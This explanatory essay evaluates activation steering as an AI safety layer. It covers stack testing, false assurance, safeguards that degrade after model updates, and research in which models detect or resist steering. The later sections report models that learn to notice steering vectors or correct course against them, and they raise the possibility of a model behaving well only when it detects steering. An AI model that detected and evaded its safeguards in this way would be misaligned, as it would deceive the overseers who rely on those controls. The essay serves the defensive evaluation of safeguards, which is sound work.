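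Governments have begun to set requirements too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code asks signatories to use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks, but leaves them to define and justify the level of risk they accept.

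Unlike LOPA, these rules don't appear to set a minimum risk reduction for each safeguard. A developer's safety case could therefore include steering that halves the risk. The reviewers would still have to decide whether the evidence supports that figure.

### Testing the stack with and without steering

The most direct evidence comes from running the whole stack on the same inputs with and without steering, keeping everything else the same. OpenAI did something similar with a new monitoring system for agents, replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But replaying only tasks that went wrong can't show whether a safeguard causes harm on tasks that went well.

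A test of steering needs demands, ordinary requests, and harmful requests that the model already refuses. The developer should not have used any of them to make the steering vector or choose its strength. Reviewers should judge the output that reaches the user after every filter, without knowing which version of the stack produced it.

Suppose that a developer tests 10,000 inputs, of which 2,000 are demands. Without steering, 100 harmful outputs reach the user.

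| | Safe with steering | Harmful with steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe without steering | 9,890 | 10 |
| Harmful without steering | 60 | 40 |

If steering prevents 60 of 100 harmful outputs but makes 10 safe outputs harmful, the number of harmful outputs falls to 50. A developer who counted only the prevented outputs would claim a 60% reduction, when the real one is 50%. For a tenfold reduction, the number would have to fall to 10.

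Some outputs would have changed even without steering, because the model samples its words at random. A second unsteered run shows how many. If 8 outputs turn from safe to harmful between the two unsteered runs, chance could account for most of the 10 that steering seemed to turn harmful.

The developer also has to adjust the results to the mix of requests in real use. A fifth of the test inputs are demands, but suppose that only 2% of real requests are. Suppose also that steering caused all 10 spoiled outputs, all from the 8,000 inputs that weren't demands. Out of 10,000 real requests, the stack would then produce about 10 harmful outputs without steering and 16 with it, even though steering halved the harm in the test.

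A fixed set of prompts can't show how well the stack holds up against people who adapt to it. Testers therefore need to look for new prompts against the stack with and without steering, and to spend the same amount of time on each version. Reusing prompts that beat the unsteered stack would favour steering, because nobody designed those prompts to get past steering.

Steering earns credit only in the stack that the developer tested. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model version, and steering vectors also depend on a model's activations. In BSI's example, yearly tests of the relief valve found no blockage in 15 years, but a steering vector may stop working at the next model update, so the developer has to repeat the test after each one. A better output filter is also a reason to retest, because it may now catch the same demands that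 steering was credited with stopping.

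## When does an unreliable control give false assurance?

False assurance occurs when someone holds a belief about safety that goes beyond the evidence and bases a decision on it. For example, an assessor might multiply the failure rates of an output filter and steering, calculate that 10 of 1,000 harmful requests would get through both, and approve the release because the limit is 20. If steering fails on 80 of the 100 requests that the filter misses, users receive 80 harmful answers, four times the limit.

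Steering still helped by reducing the number from 100 to 80. But if the recorded figure had been 100, the assessor would have refused approval, and the developer would have had to find a safeguard that brought the number down to 20. A control can therefore make a system safer and still leave users worse off than if the developer had never tried it.

A mistaken belief about steering does no damage if no decision depends on it. If the filter alone already met the limit, the developer would release the model regardless of what anyone thought of steering. A belief can give false assurance even when it is true. If nobody tested steering on the filter's misses and it happens to stop 90 of them, the release was safe by luck, and the same reasoning may fail on the next model.

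### Tests that can't reveal a failure

Some safety work makes people more confident whether or not the system is safe. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this "probative blindness" ("probative" means useful as proof). They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

One way to check for false assurance is to ask how often a useless safeguard would pass the test. Suppose an assessor thinks steering is equally likely to work or to be useless, and working steering passes 95% of the time. If useless steering passes 90% of the time, a pass should raise the assessor's confidence that steering works from 50% to only 51%. If useless steering passes 10% of the time, a pass should raise that confidence to 90%.

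A common kind of steering evaluation falls short of this standard. For example, a developer might send 200 harmful requests to a steered model, find that it refuses 197, and report a refusal rate of 98.5%. But if the unsteered model refuses 196 of the same requests, steering that had no effect would have scored 98%.

| What the developer measures | Why the result could look good even if steering fails |
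| --- | --- |
| Refusals of requests that the model mostly refuses anyway | The model's own training produces the refusals |
| Average shift towards the safe answer | Large shifts on some inputs hide reversals on others |
| Results on prompts like those used to make the vector | The failures may occur only on other kinds of prompt |
| Whether the server applied the vector | The vector may have had no effect on the answer |

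Rae and Alexander's idea fits these measurements but not all research on steering. Tan and Braun found reversals by looking at each input separately, and Goyal and Daumé found most of the damage by adding jailbreaks to plain requests. So a developer can often detect these problems by keeping the individual results or testing a wider set of prompts. An average can also be good evidence for a different purpose, such as choosing which of two vectors to develop further.

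### From an average to a release decision

The argument that steering gives false assurance has four steps. First, someone reads steering's average effect as a guarantee. Second, they multiply that figure by the failure rates of other safeguards. Third, they use the low result to justify an earlier release or a weaker safeguard elsewhere. Fourth, that decision raises the risk. The argument fails if any step fails, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

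It is well established that steering can work on average and still fail on individual inputs. In Braun's tests, it had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of them. There is less evidence that developers mistake the average for a guarantee, and few engineers would claim that a vector works on every prompt. Developers are more likely to wrongly assume that an efficacy of 50% applies equally to every kind of harm. Reporting the results for each kind would prevent this mistake.

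Multiplying failure rates is more clearly dangerous, since it understated the success rate of attacks by a factor of four for Alotaibi and Ahmed's six safeguards. A developer can avoid this error by testing the safeguards together. Asking experts to guess how often the safeguards fail together is a poor substitute. According to Rae and Alexander's *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), expert estimates of risk are not especially accurate, and combining them doesn't make them more valid. A combined estimate from five engineers might therefore look more authoritative than one engineer's estimate without being any better.

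Developers base release decisions on the risk they think remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. It criticises published work on AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, when a developer argues that a model is safe because testing found nothing wrong. That argument is only as strong as the tests' ability to find faults, so it is particularly vulnerable to probative blindness.

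Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what an organisation already believes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence, from the start of development until the system is retired. Neither view is evidence that any developer has released a model early because of steering, but the rules would allow an early release if a safety case overstated what steering does.

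Whether the risk then rises depends on what steering replaces. Suppose a filter misses 50 of 1,000 demands and human reviewers catch half of those. The developer expects steering to do as well as the reviewers and dismisses them to save money. But steering removes only 7 of the 50 misses, as in the earlier example with hard demands, so 43 remain instead of 25.

| Arrangement | Harmful answers the developer expects | Harmful answers users receive |
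| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and reviewers | 25 | 25 |
| Filter and steering | 25 | 43 |
| Filter, steering and reviewers | About 13 | About 22 |

The last row assumes that the reviewers still catch half of what reaches them. Adding steering to the existing safeguards makes the system slightly safer, but replacing the reviewers with it makes the system much less safe. Risk rises whenever steering removes a smaller share of the harm than the safeguard it replaces. If steering replaces nothing, delays nothing and causes no new harm, it can't raise the risk, however unreliable it is.

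### Why extra guards can make a site less secure

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure through shirking, overcompensation, or errors that defeat several protections at once.

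First, an added control can itself cause a failure. A second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but each extra engine might also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, each extra guard might be an insider who helps the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of 5 has a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance. In a language model, a vector added to improve honesty might also weaken the model's refusals.

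Shirking means doing less because others are there to do the job. Sagan illustrated it with a guard who is 75% effective when working alone, and assumed that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumed that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if the guards fail independently.

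| Guards | Each guard, losing 15 points | Whole force | Each guard, losing 15% | Whole force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

Six guards are useless in Sagan's version but much better than one in Bunn's. Bunn pointed out that there were no public data on how strong these effects are, and that Sagan had given a warning without recommending against more guards. Extra guards can also make each other more effective, because they make it possible to require two people for critical tasks, and one traitor matters less among 20 guards than among 5. Bunn suggested settling the matter with mock attacks, which US nuclear sites already ran.

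A reviewer who knows that an answer has already passed through steering and a filter may read it less carefully. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 40%, steering has to remove at least a sixth (about 17%) of the harm that would otherwise reach the reviewer to make up for the drop. In the example with hard demands, it removed 14%, which is slightly too little.

Overcompensation means taking more risk because of the added protection. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force. Shared errors made security fall as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the shared errors worse. Overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system in a critical state where a shared error could easily do serious damage. The simulation was simplified, but the same thing could happen to an AI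 developer. A developer who uses all the safety gained from steering to release a more dangerous model has no margin left when one disguise gets past both steering and the filter.

Economists and psychologists call the individual version risk compensation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had saved few lives overall, because protected drivers drove less carefully. If he was right, seat belts should have led to more deaths among people outside the car. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence of this effect in 2003. Research on bicycle helmets has also found little evidence that wearing one makes people ride more dangerously.

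These findings are a reason not to assume that every new safeguard makes people careless. They are less reassuring about AI developers, because a developer with a fixed risk limit can release a model once its estimated risk is under the limit, whereas cyclists have no written rule that lets them ride faster with a helmet. Counting steering as a safety layer lowers the estimate, so it can allow a release even if everyone involved is as careful as before.

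### Safeguards that stop working after an update

An accurate assessment can become wrong within a month, because developers often update their models and a steering vector is a fixed list of numbers made for one version. If the next version's activations have the same number of dimensions, the server will add the old vector without reporting an error, whether or not it still has the intended effect.

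Suppose the refusal direction in the old model is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (2, 0), so steering moves an activation 2 units towards refusal. An update then changes the refusal direction to (0.6, 0.8). The same vector now moves the activation only 1.2 units towards refusal and 1.6 units at right angles to that direction, with unknown effects.

There is good evidence that directions shift when a model is updated, though it comes from probes rather than steering. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models, updated the models and retested the probes without changing them. Duan measured the chance that a probe scores a random positive example, such as a harmful prompt, higher than a random negative one. Storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory reduced this chance by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning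 did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

The damage also depended on what the probe was trained to detect. Probes for private information had a large drop in accuracy in 57% of cases, but those for refusal in only 8%, which is a good sign for refusal steering. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still in the models but had moved. In one test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning the old and new activations. This method needs no new labels, but someone has to notice that a probe is damaged before they can repair it.

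The usual check can miss a serious change in a probe's behavior after a model update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, in the worst case rising from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it at least halved, so the probe had become more permissive than its developer intended.

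Yet the chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons. For example, suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful ones score 6 and 7, and the threshold is 5. If an update adds 3 to every score, the harmful prompts still rank highest, but two of the harmless prompts now reach the threshold. A check based on ranking caught only 2% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a check that estimated the new rate by scoring stored harmless prompts caught 92%.

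Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, came closer to testing steering itself. They wrote the effect of steering permanently into the weights of five models, rather than adding a vector during each run. One edit reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised it to 61%, although only about one in a thousand training examples contained a refusal. Training with a reward model left it at 7%.

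An engineer who inspected the weights would have thought that nothing had changed, because fine-tuning had undone only 0.4% of the edit on average. But the models were refusing again through a different mechanism. In this case that made them safer, since the edit had suppressed refusals. Glass and colleagues didn't test whether an edit that promotes refusal would lose its effect in the same way, but they recommend checking the behaviour again after further training.

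Another edit made answers shorter. Fine-tuning removed 27% of this effect on average, but three models kept all of it, one kept less than a third and one lost it entirely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) adds some evidence that vectors can survive a change of model. Most of its vectors, which improved mathematical reasoning, still gave a worthwhile gain when moved between related models, such as a base model and its chat version. So an update doesn't always ruin a vector, but a developer can't tell from the average what will happen to a particular one.

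### Can models detect or resist steering?

A model might also become able to detect steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether an operator had added a concept, such as London, to their activations. They then tested the models on 121 concepts absent from the training data.

The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the additions and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported an addition when there wasn't one. Without the special training, no model detected more than 8.1%. The trained models largely failed to detect vectors unless they pointed in much the same direction as those used in training.

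Detecting steering didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This may be partly because strong steering made the originals produce nonsense, while the trained versions stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% with no steering applied.

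Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude only that safety researchers shouldn't assume steering is invisible to the model. A model that can detect steering could, in principle, give false assurance by behaving well only when it detects steering. Their experiments don't show any model doing so.

Some evidence suggests that a model can resist steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by describing standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

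Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of about 4,900 steered runs, while the four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Instructing the larger model to stop when it noticed itself going off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. These figures would miss any correction that the model didn't announce. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, so some of the recovery was a reaction to the text already written.

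A 3.8% rate of resistance would hardly matter for a safeguard that already fails half the time. The result is more worrying as a sign of what stronger models might do, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same resistance could interfere with useful steering. It is unclear how far this applies to safety vectors. An answer about probability becomes plainly irrelevant when it is steered towards body positions, but a refusal of a harmful request makes sense in context, so the model has less to correct.

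A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports a small test in which the author tried to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author then tried a geography question and a question about planets on the three smaller models, and the range of steering strengths that worked again narrowed as the models got larger. Readers objected that the author had used the simplest kind of steering, and one reported no clear limit with a different method on models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author suspected that false facts are unusually hard to steer towards, and described the post as a warning rather than a solution. Three factual questions are too few to show that steering will stop working, but the results give developers a reason to repeat their tests on larger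 models.

### Can a safeguard mislead people if nobody counts it?

Defenders of steering can reply that these arguments count against trusting it but not against using it, since it can mislead only people who rely on it. If an assessor gives steering no credit, no risk calculation includes its average effect, and an unnoticed failure after an update leaves the recorded risk unchanged.

Airbus's uncredited flight programs and the alarms that chemical plants leave out of their risk calculations offer some support for this reply, since people could benefit from them without knowing how often they failed.

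People can rely on a safeguard even when a risk assessment leaves it out. Ghaffarzadegan reports Carroll's view that the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe. Bunn describes guards at some US nuclear plants who said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. He thought they would be more likely to stay and fight if the force were larger, so a larger force could improve their response without any change to the risk assessment. With the Therac-25, confidence in software checks made the machine less safe, because it led the manufacturer to leave out hardware interlocks that earlier machines had.

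A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the official review, said that the aircraft's safety case had produced a large amount of paper declaring it safe while missing obvious risks, and that safety cases had "lulled people into a sense of false security". The accident shows that a formal assessment can't be trusted to keep unjustified confidence out of decisions. It doesn't refute the defenders' reply, though, because the Nimrod's safety case was a formal claim that people were meant to rely on.

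A developer can also give steering credit without realising it. Suppose the limit is 20 harmful answers per 1,000 demands. The developer tests the finished product with steering on, finds 18 and releases it. Nobody lists steering as a safety layer or uses its failure rate in a calculation. But without steering, the test would have found 30 harmful answers, so the release depended on it.

The figure of 18 is sound evidence on the day of the test, because the test covers the whole stack. If an update later makes the vector useless, the figure rises to 30 without any error message, and nothing prompts anyone to check steering because the safety case has no entry for it. To find out whether steering is really uncredited, the developer has to switch it off and see whether the product still meets the limit.
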